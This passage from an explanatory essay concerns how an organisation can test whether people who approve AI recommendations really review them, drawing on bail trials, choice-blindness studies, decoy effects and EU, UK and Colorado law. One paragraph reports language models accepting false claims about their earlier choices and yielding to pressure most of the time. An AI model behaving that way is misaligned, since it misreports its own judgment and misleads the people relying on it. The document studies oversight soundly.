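Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of sound recommendations. If the approvers who saw the history approved 22 more sound plans, they must have wrongly refused about 22 fewer. They also approved 13 fewer bad plans, so they must have refused about 13 more. The office can estimate how much the history helped without knowing whether any particular refused plan would have worked, although it can't tell how many plans either group wrongly refused in total. With 600 jobs in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 in the number that turned out well, so the office would want more than one year's results.

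In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in a trial at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided whether newly arrested people could go free on a signed promise to return or had to deposit money first (cash bail). An algorithm scored the risk that each person would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and produced a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation. Their interim analysis covered 1,891 cases.

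The judge made the same decision as the algorithm in 69.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% of cases after seeing it. By the formula used earlier for hidden recommendations, that is a switch rate of about 19%, compared with 85% in the example office. The judge clearly wasn't rubber-stamping the recommendations, but seeing them didn't significantly improve the decisions. The judge misclassified about the same share of people with and without the recommendations, either by releasing someone who then missed court or reoffended, or by demanding bail from someone who wouldn't have done either.

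No group of defendants had their cases decided by the algorithm alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues needed a different method to compare it with the judge. They knew what happened when the judge released someone, but not what a person would have done if the judge demanded bail and the algorithm would have released them. They therefore calculated the algorithm's best and worst possible results. Even within those limits, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Recommendations from the language model Llama 3, based on the same information, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

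Again, which decision-maker is better depends on how bad each mistake is considered to be. With missed court dates as the outcome, the judge was clearly preferable if demanding bail unnecessarily was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. With violent crime as the outcome, the judge was preferable even if it was only 0.35 times as bad. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the algorithm was clearly preferable, though the result was ambiguous at many of them.

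The finding seems to contradict the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which most judges did worse than an algorithm. Differences in severity may explain part of this. That study's algorithm released the same share of defendants as each judge, whereas the one in Dane County recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A stricter decision-maker will require bail unnecessarily more often, even if it is equally good at distinguishing high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. The Dane County algorithm's problem may have been a badly placed threshold rather than a poor ability to make that distinction, and its performance is weak evidence of how a more lenient version would have done.

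Other research suggests that inconsistency makes judges less accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study that trained a model to predict judges' decisions, without information about which defendants went on to offend. The model did better than the judges at reducing crime, presumably because it applied their own habits more consistently.

The example office can calculate its own best and worst cases for the AI alone. Suppose that 39 of the 1,128 recommended plans its approvers accepted failed, as did eight of the 72 plans they chose in place of the AI's recommendations, for a total of 47 failures. The AI alone would have had 39 failures if all 72 refused recommendations would have gone well, and 111 if all of them would have failed. Because 47 falls between those figures, the office can't tell from its records whether its approvers helped. The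 range is narrower when approvers rarely disagree with the AI. If they accept every plan, the office can measure the AI's failure rate exactly, but its approvers don't prevent any of the failures.

The engineers' comparisons help narrow this range, but engineers can miss a fault that would have appeared only on site. The office could carry out a few refused plans chosen at random, after a second person confirms that they are safe, but only for small repairs that are easy to undo and never for a ceiling. Results also take time and care to interpret. A patch may hold for three years before it leaks, and a careless contractor can make a sound plan fail. Contractors shouldn't know whether the approver overruled the AI, because they might work more carefully on a plan that someone had argued over.

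The missing results also affect what approvers learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that combinations of people and AI did better when people received both explanations and feedback on results. Normally, an approver hears about the bad plans she approved, because a parent complains or a ceiling leaks, but she almost never hears that a plan she refused would have been fine. If complaints are her only feedback, she will probably become quicker to refuse without getting better at telling good plans from bad, so the office should also give her the engineers' verdicts on her refusals.

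## Checking that the menu offers a real choice

The tests so far don't examine the plans themselves. The assessor has to do this too, because even an attentive approver can do little good if the plans hardly differ, if they all share the same flaw, or if the alternatives are so poor that almost any approver would pick the recommended one.

### How much the choice can change

Suppose the example office's AI drafts three plans for replacing a school's windows, with expected costs of 100, 101 and 102 units, including disruption and later repairs as well as the builder's bill. The approver's choice can change the expected cost by at most 2%, and choosing at random would give an average of 101. If the AI recommends the cheapest plan, choosing a different one can only raise the expected cost.

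The assessor can calculate the same figure for any menu:

menu gap = (expected cost of the worst plan − expected cost of the best plan) / expected cost of the best plan

Outside engineers can estimate the costs, or the office can use a fixed scoring rule, such as two units for each day a classroom stays shut. Either way, the comparison should be based on the plans' results, not their wording, because plans titled "Protect", "Renew" and "Transform" may all involve hiring the same contractor for the same fortnight, while two plans that read almost identically may differ in a date that puts one plan's work in exam week.

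Risks need a separate comparison, because an average can hide them. Suppose one plan always costs 100, while another costs 90 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,090 in the other case, when a ceiling collapses. Both have an expected cost of 100, so the menu gap between them is zero, but most cities would prefer one to the other.

Errors in the estimates also make plans look more different than they are. If an engineer's estimates are typically off by 5%, three plans with the same true cost will show an average gap of about 8.5%, because the assessor compares the highest and lowest of three noisy numbers. One remedy is to have the first engineer name the best and worst plans and use a second engineer's estimates to measure the gap between them.

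A menu of similar plans may be harmless when all the plans are good. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes critical-care clinicians using AI predictions to choose treatments. Some were reassured that the options made no significant difference to a patient's risk of dying, and followed their usual practice. An approver in that position can reasonably sign quickly and spend her time on a harder job.

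But the office then can't count her signature as a safeguard, and somebody still has to establish that the plans are good, which comparing them with one another won't do. Suppose an engineer who hasn't seen the menu drafts a plan for the windows that would cost 80 units. The approver's choice could change the cost by only 2 units, while leaving a plan like the engineer's off the menu had already cost the city 20. The approver can't see what the AI left out, so the assessor should commission outside plans like this for a random sample of jobs.

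### Similar answers from one model and from several

Some menus are likely to be narrow. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models the same 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real variety.

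Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, so a score of 0.8 is less striking than it looks next to the score of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated questions. Some of the effect remains after this comparison, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

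Puzzles with a known set of correct solutions avoid the problem of scoring text. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models logic puzzles and planning tasks that each had several valid solutions. Each model repeatedly favoured one solution, and on one set of puzzles any two models shared a favourite 63% to 91% of the time, compared with about 30% by chance. On puzzles with six solutions, three of the models gave the least common one only 4% to 10% of the time, but nearly always found it when extra facts ruled out the rest.

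The favoured option often depended on the order of the options in the prompt. In calendar tasks it was the earliest free time, so an office that uses AI to schedule repairs should check whether all three plans start in the first available week.

Running the AI again may not produce alternatives either. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave each clinical case to 12 models ten times. Eleven of the models made the same decision every time on the typical case, even though physicians often disagreed. The agent in Anthropic's trial with analysts was similarly consistent when it had no assigned lean.

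An assessor can measure this by running the office's AI 30 times on the leaking school roof and having engineers sort the recommended plans by approach. The effective number of approaches is

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If 24 runs recommend a summer replacement, four a patch and two a whole new roof, the shares are 80%, 13% and 7%. The effective number of approaches is then about 1.5, compared with 3 if all three were equally common. The test should use the office's own software, because *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that answers varied less when a program requested a fixed format than when a person asked in chat.

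How the office requests the plans also matters. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared sets of ideas for products that students could buy for under $50. They scored diversity as one minus the average similarity.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Four vendors' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen personas | 0.757 |
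| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, asked for many ideas at once | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, asked for one idea in each separate session | 0.452 |

The last row suggests that an office may not get a real choice if it asks three copies of one model for a plan each. Asking one copy for three different plans would probably work better, and giving each plan its own constraint might work better still. For example, the office could require one plan to keep every classroom open and another to last 20 years.

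Pooling vendors helped less than the table suggests, because the most varied single model scored 0.756 alone. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may differ. Other evidence on mixing models conflicts. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different models favour different valid answers, which suggests that mixing them should help. But *IDEAFix* (2026) found that different models' solutions remained alike even when prompts made individual ideas more novel.

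### Menus with no acceptable plan

Three plans can be quite different and all be unacceptable. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sets out the limit this places on anyone choosing among several models' answers. If every option is wrong in a share β of cases, then

share of right choices ≤ 1 − β

however good the chooser is. In Chen's tests, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted only 2.3%. An assessor should therefore count the all-bad menus directly instead of inferring their number from how similar the plans are.

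In the office, a menu can lack an acceptable plan only if its recommended plan is flawed, so the engineers need to grade the alternatives on only about 60 menus a year. If they find no acceptable plan on 24 of those, β is 24/1,200, or 2%, and even a perfect approver who had to pick from each menu would choose at most 1,176 sound plans.

This count also changes how to interpret the 35% catch rate. The office's approvers stopped 21 of the 60 flawed recommendations, each time by switching to a sound plan. So they caught 58% of the 36 flawed recommendations that had a sound alternative and none of the 24 that didn't. They may be much better at choosing between plans than at rejecting every plan on the menu.

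People may not reject a whole menu even when they dislike everything on it. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), some pilots using a decision aid took the option the AI recommended when they were not satisfied with any they had considered. Falling back on the recommendation would not protect against a menu where every option is bad.

Approvers need a "none of these" button on the same screen as the plans, and using it should take no more effort than accepting a plan. The screen should also show what happens after they press it, such as an engineer drafting a new plan by the following day. If rejecting every plan for a leaking roof moves the repair to the back of a six-week queue, accepting the least bad plan may be the best choice.

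To test whether approvers use the button, the assessor can put the same flaw into all three plans on 20 of the year's 60 planted-error menus and block all three from taking effect. Suppose the approvers refuse the whole menu five times, choose an unmarked plan six times and accept the recommended plan nine times. Counting every refusal of the recommended plan as a catch would give a catch rate of 55%. But the approvers accepted a flawed plan in 15 of the 20 cases, so the catch rate is actually 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%.

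The assessor can compare these results with those from the other 40 planted-error menus, where only the recommended plan has the flaw. A missing scaffolding cost stands out when the other two budgets include one. If approvers catch far fewer flaws when all three plans share them, they are probably finding errors by comparing the plans. As with any catch rate, the assessor also needs the false-refusal rate, which here is how often approvers click "none of these" on menus that contain a sound plan.

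Drawing the plans from different vendors' models may not prevent shared flaws. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If two models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families instead of related models lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 under one way of reading the models' judgments. Suppose the same correlations held for two models that each write a flawed plan for one job in ten. Both plans would be flawed on 4.2% of jobs with related models and 3.3% with unrelated ones. Halving the related models' error rates would reduce the 4.2% to 2.0%. In the experiment itself, changing families lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under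 another way of reading the judgments it slightly raised them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall.

### Alternatives that flatter the recommended plan

About half of the plans on the office's menus are sound, so most menus have a large gap between the best and worst plan. But the AI recommends most of the sound plans, 1,140 a year, which leaves about 660 sound plans among the 2,400 alternatives (28%). An approver who accepts the recommended plan may only be avoiding two bad alternatives.

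Even though the AI may have only one good plan for each job, adding a weak alternative can make a similar plan look better than it is. Psychologists call this the decoy effect. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated it with 153 business students. In one of the paper's examples, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50, while another costs $2.60 and is rated 70. A third is then added at $3.00, also rated 70. It is clearly worse than the second, which is cheaper and just as good, but not clearly worse than the first. Hardly anyone should want the third beer, but it makes the second look like better value.

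Across six kinds of product, adding such a decoy raised the share of choices going to the option it resembled by about nine percentage points, although the decoy itself received only about 2%. Most theories of choice had assumed that adding an option could never make an existing one more popular.

The effect depends heavily on presentation. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found no sign of it in 19 experiments where people could taste, see or otherwise judge the options without relying only on numbers. They also offered people a safe gamble and a risky one. When the odds were written as percentages, adding a decoy raised the share choosing the risky gamble from 14% to 28%. When the odds were drawn as a shaded wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* likewise describes the effect as robust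 with numbers but rare when people choose between visual options.

An AI's menu often lists a cost, a number of weeks and a risk score for each plan, and decoys work in this kind of presentation. They may not work on professional approvers, who know the buildings and have more to lose than students making hypothetical choices between beers. The decoy also has to be recognisably worse. *Testing the decoy effect to increase interest in colorectal cancer screening* found that adding an inferior option made people more willing to be screened, but the size of the effect depended on how clearly the better option beat it.

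The office can test whether an inferior alternative on its menus makes the recommended plan look better. The assessor first finds menus where the recommended plan is at least as good as one alternative on every listed measure and better on at least one, while the other alternative has some advantage over both. The assessor then removes the inferior plan from a random half of these menus. Approvers lose no useful option, and the recommended plan's share of choices should stay the same or rise slightly. If the share falls instead, the inferior plan was making the recommended one look better.

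Suppose approvers take the recommended plan on 141 of 150 full menus (94%) and on 129 of 150 shortened ones (86%). The decoy effect is then eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 15. Part of that difference could come from the shorter screen, since approvers may read plans more carefully when there are only two.

To keep the number of plans the same, the assessor can replace the weak alternative with a sound plan from an engineer. Some approvers will then choose the new plan on its merits, which would lower the recommended plan's share even without a decoy effect. The assessor should therefore compare the two versions only on how approvers split between the recommended plan and the alternative that appears in both.

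Better alternatives may also help approvers switch from a plan they would otherwise keep. In the randomised trial *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, doctors who saw two or more suitable alternatives were more likely to switch a patient from the existing treatment plan to one of them. If the office's approvers respond the same way, engineers should grade the plans the approvers switch to.

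## Whether approvers' explanations show that they chose

Organisations that want proof of review often ask approvers to tick a box saying that they reviewed the case, or to write a sentence or two explaining their choice. The tick makes approvers answerable if something goes wrong, but it is poor evidence of review because careless approvers have to tick the box too. A written reason contains more information, but even a good one doesn't prove that the approver weighed the plans. In the Anthropic trial, the analysts wrote competent reasons, but 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

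### How well people know what influenced them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, not by observing what did. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

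People also report influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have much the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on common sense about what moves readers.

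Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, though their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Critics objected to some of the statistics and found signs in a reanalysis that people have some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study has been misread, because knowing what caused a decision differs from being aware of making it. A shopper might accurately remember comparing two pairs without knowing that the position of the stockings influenced the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an assessor, who needs to know what caused the decision.

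Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and seems a plausible cause of what they did. An AI's recommendation is both, so approvers might describe its effect better than shoppers described the effect of an item's position. An experiment with estate agents gives some reason to doubt this, because a house's listing price is also a noticeable and plausible influence.

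In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had real estate agents spend 20 minutes touring a house in Tucson, Arizona, with a ten-page information packet. The packets were identical except for the listing price. The textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* gives the results for a house officially appraised at $135,000.

| Listing price in the packet | Agents' average appraisal |
|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,204 |
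| $129,900 | $126,772 |
| $139,900 | $125,041 |
| $149,900 | $128,754 |

In *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* (Lin, 2015), raising the listing price by $30,000 raised agents' average appraisal by $14,550, or 49% as much. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. Most of that increase in appraisals came between the two lowest listing prices. The study had 47 agents, so each average comes from only about 12 people.

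Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations. Students in the same experiment were influenced just as heavily, but Requarth (2026) notes in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that the students admitted it, while the agents largely denied it. Some agents may have known the price influenced them but preferred not to say so, because clients pay them for independent judgment. Approvers have the same motive, because admitting that they followed the AI may suggest that the office doesn't need them.

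Later studies confirm that a suggested price influences valuations. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* found an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. In *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026) gave 170 Polish property professionals a description of a flat with a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 złoty. Their average valuations were 195,882 and 267,508 złoty, an index of 46%. More experienced participants were no more accurate.

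### Giving reasons for a choice one didn't make

Some experiments swap what people chose before asking for their reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants reported only 13% of these swaps as they happened. According to the British Psychological Society, they explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

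The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), researchers swapped jams and teas that participants had just picked, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had first said.

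*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to choices between AI answers. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one, a task companies use to train AI systems. Four times per participant, the next page showed the rejected answer, labeled as the participant's selection, with a request to justify the choice. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

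One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". However, the texts were unfamiliar, the choice had no consequences, and participants agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56% of the time. Many of their choices were probably close to random, so participants had little preference to defend.

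Replacing the person with a second AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu also had 15 language models choose between answers, then calmly told each that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time while their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models give a choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Pressure was more effective, and among the 13 models with a clean test, the median model yielded 91% of the time when told that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider.

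### Blindness or silence

People may notice that their choice has been swapped and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer. Eight times per person, the screen showed the rejected picture as the chosen one. Participants objected to between 56% and 60% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers showed them all the pairs and asked which had been swapped. Participants picked out 83% of the unreported swaps involving colour photographs and 29% of those involving black-and-white faces. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, a sign of surprise.

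Many of those who stayed silent thought they had pressed the wrong key, that the computer had made an error, or that the mismatch was part of the experiment. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, eight said they had made up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. Johansson told BPS that interviews after the 2005 study ruled out reluctance to speak up, but the newer evidence suggests that at least part of the effect comes from people noticing the swap and not saying so. Other studies show a similar gap between immediate and later detection. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people detected 19% of swaps at once and 61% by the end. Some of these later detections could be hindsight, because people who learn about a trick may overestimate what they noticed.

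*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that forgetting doesn't fully explain choice blindness either. Participants in that study detected 40.5% of 264 altered ratings. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice, and they cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands. An approver who knows a building well should therefore be better at noticing a swap than someone comparing strangers' faces.

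Suppose the office is about to carry out a plan the approver didn't choose. If she doesn't notice, or notices but assumes the computer must be right and says nothing, the wrong plan goes ahead. Both failures are equally dangerous in a safety check, but they need different remedies. Someone who missed the swap needs a clearer screen or more time, while someone who kept quiet needs an easy way to object.

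### Returning a different plan

The example office can run a swap test on its confirmation screen. Suppose an approver selects plan B for the school roof. The next screen has a prompt to confirm her choice, but it describes plan C by its cost, dates and work, without the plan's letter or the AI's mark. She can confirm it or press a button labelled "this is not the plan I chose". Either way, the system reveals the test and restores her real choice. The swapped plan needs the same blocks and advance notice as a planted error. Advance notice does not necessarily invalidate the result, because the warnings in the identification study made people notice swaps sooner but not more often.

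Suppose the office swaps 40 choices over a year and its approvers object to 26, or 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. In the other 14 cases, they would have authorised a repair that nobody had chosen. Some may have clicked through without reading, and others may have noticed and kept quiet, or decided that plan C was fine after all. To tell these cases apart, the office can ask approvers, before revealing the test, whether anything looked wrong. It should ask the same question after some ordinary confirmations, to show how often approvers report a problem that isn't there. The assessor should swap only plans that differ in something important, since missing a two-day change in the start date proves little.

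An approver who objects to plan C has shown that she knows what she is authorising, but not why she chose it. Someone who reads only the recommended plan and always signs it would easily pass this test, because she would recognise that plan C is different.

The office's approvers take the recommended plan 94% of the time, so about 38 of 40 random swaps would replace it with an alternative. The reverse swap is more revealing, because if an approver refuses the recommended plan and then signs it when the confirmation screen shows it again, her refusal did not protect anyone. The office has only 72 refusals a year, so the assessor could deliberately include a quarter of them, or 18.

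### Testing what the approver knows

Another test is to ask the approver for the strongest objection to the plan she approved. Two outside engineers list the plan's main weaknesses beforehand, and the assessor checks whether her answer matches any of them. If the plan is to replace part of a roof during the summer and she can't name a serious drawback, she probably didn't weigh it against the alternatives. A good answer is weaker evidence that she did, because she may have copied it from the AI's list of risks or thought of it only when asked. The test works better when the AI's text omits at least one important weakness.

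Factual questions about the plans an approver didn't choose are easier to score. After she decides, the system hides the menu and asks, for instance, which plan would close the gym. The follow-share formula corrects these scores for guessing if the number of plans is replaced with the number of possible answers.

Suppose the office asks its approvers 180 four-choice questions about the plans they didn't choose, and they get 99 right. That is 55%, but after correcting for guessing, the share known is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75, or 40%. If they get 85% right on the plans they chose, the share known for those plans is 80%. They know twice as much about the plan they sign as about the alternatives, which suggests that they often don't compare them closely. But an approver may sensibly stop reading a plan once she sees that it costs twice the budget. The assessor should also try the questions on engineers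 who haven't seen the plans, because they may be able to guess some answers, such as that a full roof replacement costs the most.

High scores don't show independence. The three approvers in the earlier example of random marks had very different follow shares. Suppose they also answered questions about all three plans on each menu.

| Approver | Share of facts known | Follow share |
|---|---|---|
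| First | 85% | 100% |
| Second | 80% | 19% |
| Third | 20% | 10% |

The first approver understands the plans and still takes whichever one the AI recommends. The third knows little about them but mostly ignores the recommendation, perhaps because she always picks the middle price. Only the second both understands the plans and chooses somewhat independently of the recommendation. The analysts in the Anthropic trial resembled the first approver more than the third, since they worked on the analysis for about an hour and still had a follow share of 72%.

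Records of which documents an approver opened can give an upper limit on how many decisions involved a comparison. Suppose the office's approvers opened all three full plans in 420 of 1,200 decisions, only the recommended plan in 600, and none in 180. They could have compared the full plans on screen in at most 35% of decisions. Like time per decision, these records leave out anything they read on paper or already knew, and an opened file may go unread. The order of events also matters, because someone who selects plan B and then opens the other two may be doing so only to make the record look complete.

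Records of which files approvers opened are more useful when some plans contain planted errors. If an approver misses an error such as an omitted scaffolding cost, the records show whether she opened the budget. Managers shouldn't set a target for opened files, because approvers can meet it by opening files without reading them.

### What written reasons are good for

A written reason can be useful even if it doesn't describe what caused the choice. Writing it may lead the approver to reread the plan and notice a problem. The written reason also gives colleagues a claim they can challenge. A court of appeal can review a judge's reasons without knowing what caused the judge's decision, and an office can review an approver's reasons in the same way.

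Reasons also let the office compare an approver's expectations with what happened. A specific prediction such as "the patch would fail before the 2029 refit" is easier to check than "Plan B is best value". After 50 such predictions, the office may find that an approver judges roofs well and delays poorly. The office should ask for reasons for acceptances as well as refusals, which the Polish job centres did not do.

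The office can also ask the approver what fact would have changed her decision. Suppose she writes that she would have chosen the patch if the school had needed its hall in July. To test this, the assessor can look for later jobs where that condition holds and see whether she chooses a patch. The test works best when the AI's recommendation doesn't change with the condition, since otherwise she may only be following the recommendation again.

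The office can measure whether writing a reason improves attention by requiring one in a random half of its cases and comparing the catch rates for planted errors. With 60 planted errors a year, 30 in each half, the rates would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so a modest benefit would take several years to detect. The office should also check how many reasons contain a relevant fact that isn't in the AI's argument. An approver who writes that the caretaker reported a second leak last week has given the office information the AI didn't, even if she would have signed plan B anyway.

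## What laws accept as proof of real review

Several laws treat an automated decision differently if a person really reviewed it. Real review often exempts the decision from some rules, so organisations have a strong reason to claim it.

Most of these laws cover decisions about individuals, such as loans, jobs and benefits, so the example office's repair plans would probably fall outside them. To test the office's figures against these laws, suppose it also uses AI to recommend whom to hire, and its approvers treat those recommendations as they treat repair plans.

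### European data protection law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, because an employer could pay someone to click "approve".

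Under guidelines that Europe's data protection regulators revised in 2018, human oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automated profile without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

An assessor can measure actual influence, but the guidelines set no method or minimum. The standard is also easy to meet, since an approver who refused 6% of recommendations at random would influence the results without improving them.

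In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated people's probability of repaying and sent the scores to banks, which made the lending decisions. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

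This is an agreement rate, so it doesn't show how many decisions the score changed. The Court of Justice set no threshold. A bank that wanted to contest the point would do better to measure its switch rate than to cite its agreement rate.

National courts have also looked at what reviewers do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had. Uber lost because it lacked evidence, without anyone having to prove that the reviewers were careless.

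### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that employers use in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to over-rely on output, especially when the system recommends decisions.

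Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions do not prevent it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. It doesn't require similar testing of the people who oversee these systems, so an employer could know its hiring software's error rate precisely without knowing whether its staff ever catch an error.

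Article 14's strictest human check applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require anyone to test how well these reviewers catch errors. Two reviewers who each catch 35% of errors would together catch 58% if their misses were independent, but barely more than 35% if they missed mostly the same ones.

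Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The date it starts to apply to an employer therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

Keeping evidence for an inspector is a separate problem. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a Commission web forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI. Six months later, the hospital can usually show that she overrode it, but often can't show what she saw or which version of the model advised her. Another contributor adds that nobody can reconstruct these details unless the system recorded them at the time. The example office could save a copy of each approval screen, which would also help an assessor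 judge whether a missed flaw was visible.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can specify cases that do or do not qualify. The Act also relaxed the general restriction on solely automated decisions, so unless a decision uses sensitive data such as health records, organisations can usually automate it if they offer safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention afterwards.

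The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces these rules, had already described meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers should weigh the AI's recommendation, consider all available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The guidance also describes analysing how often and why reviewers accept or reject the AI's output as a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed it, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

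The guidance makes sensible use of acceptance rates. When reviewers routinely agree with the AI, the organisation has to show with other evidence that they genuinely assessed its recommendations. But the guidance doesn't specify what would demonstrate this, and the usual evidence is a written reason, which the Anthropic trial showed to be weak.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado has gone further by presuming that the AI influenced the decision. Senate Bill 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. The attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume material influence if an AI produced a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the employer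 reviewed it before or during the decision.

The employer can rebut the presumption. Staney, quoting the adopted text, lists evidence that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
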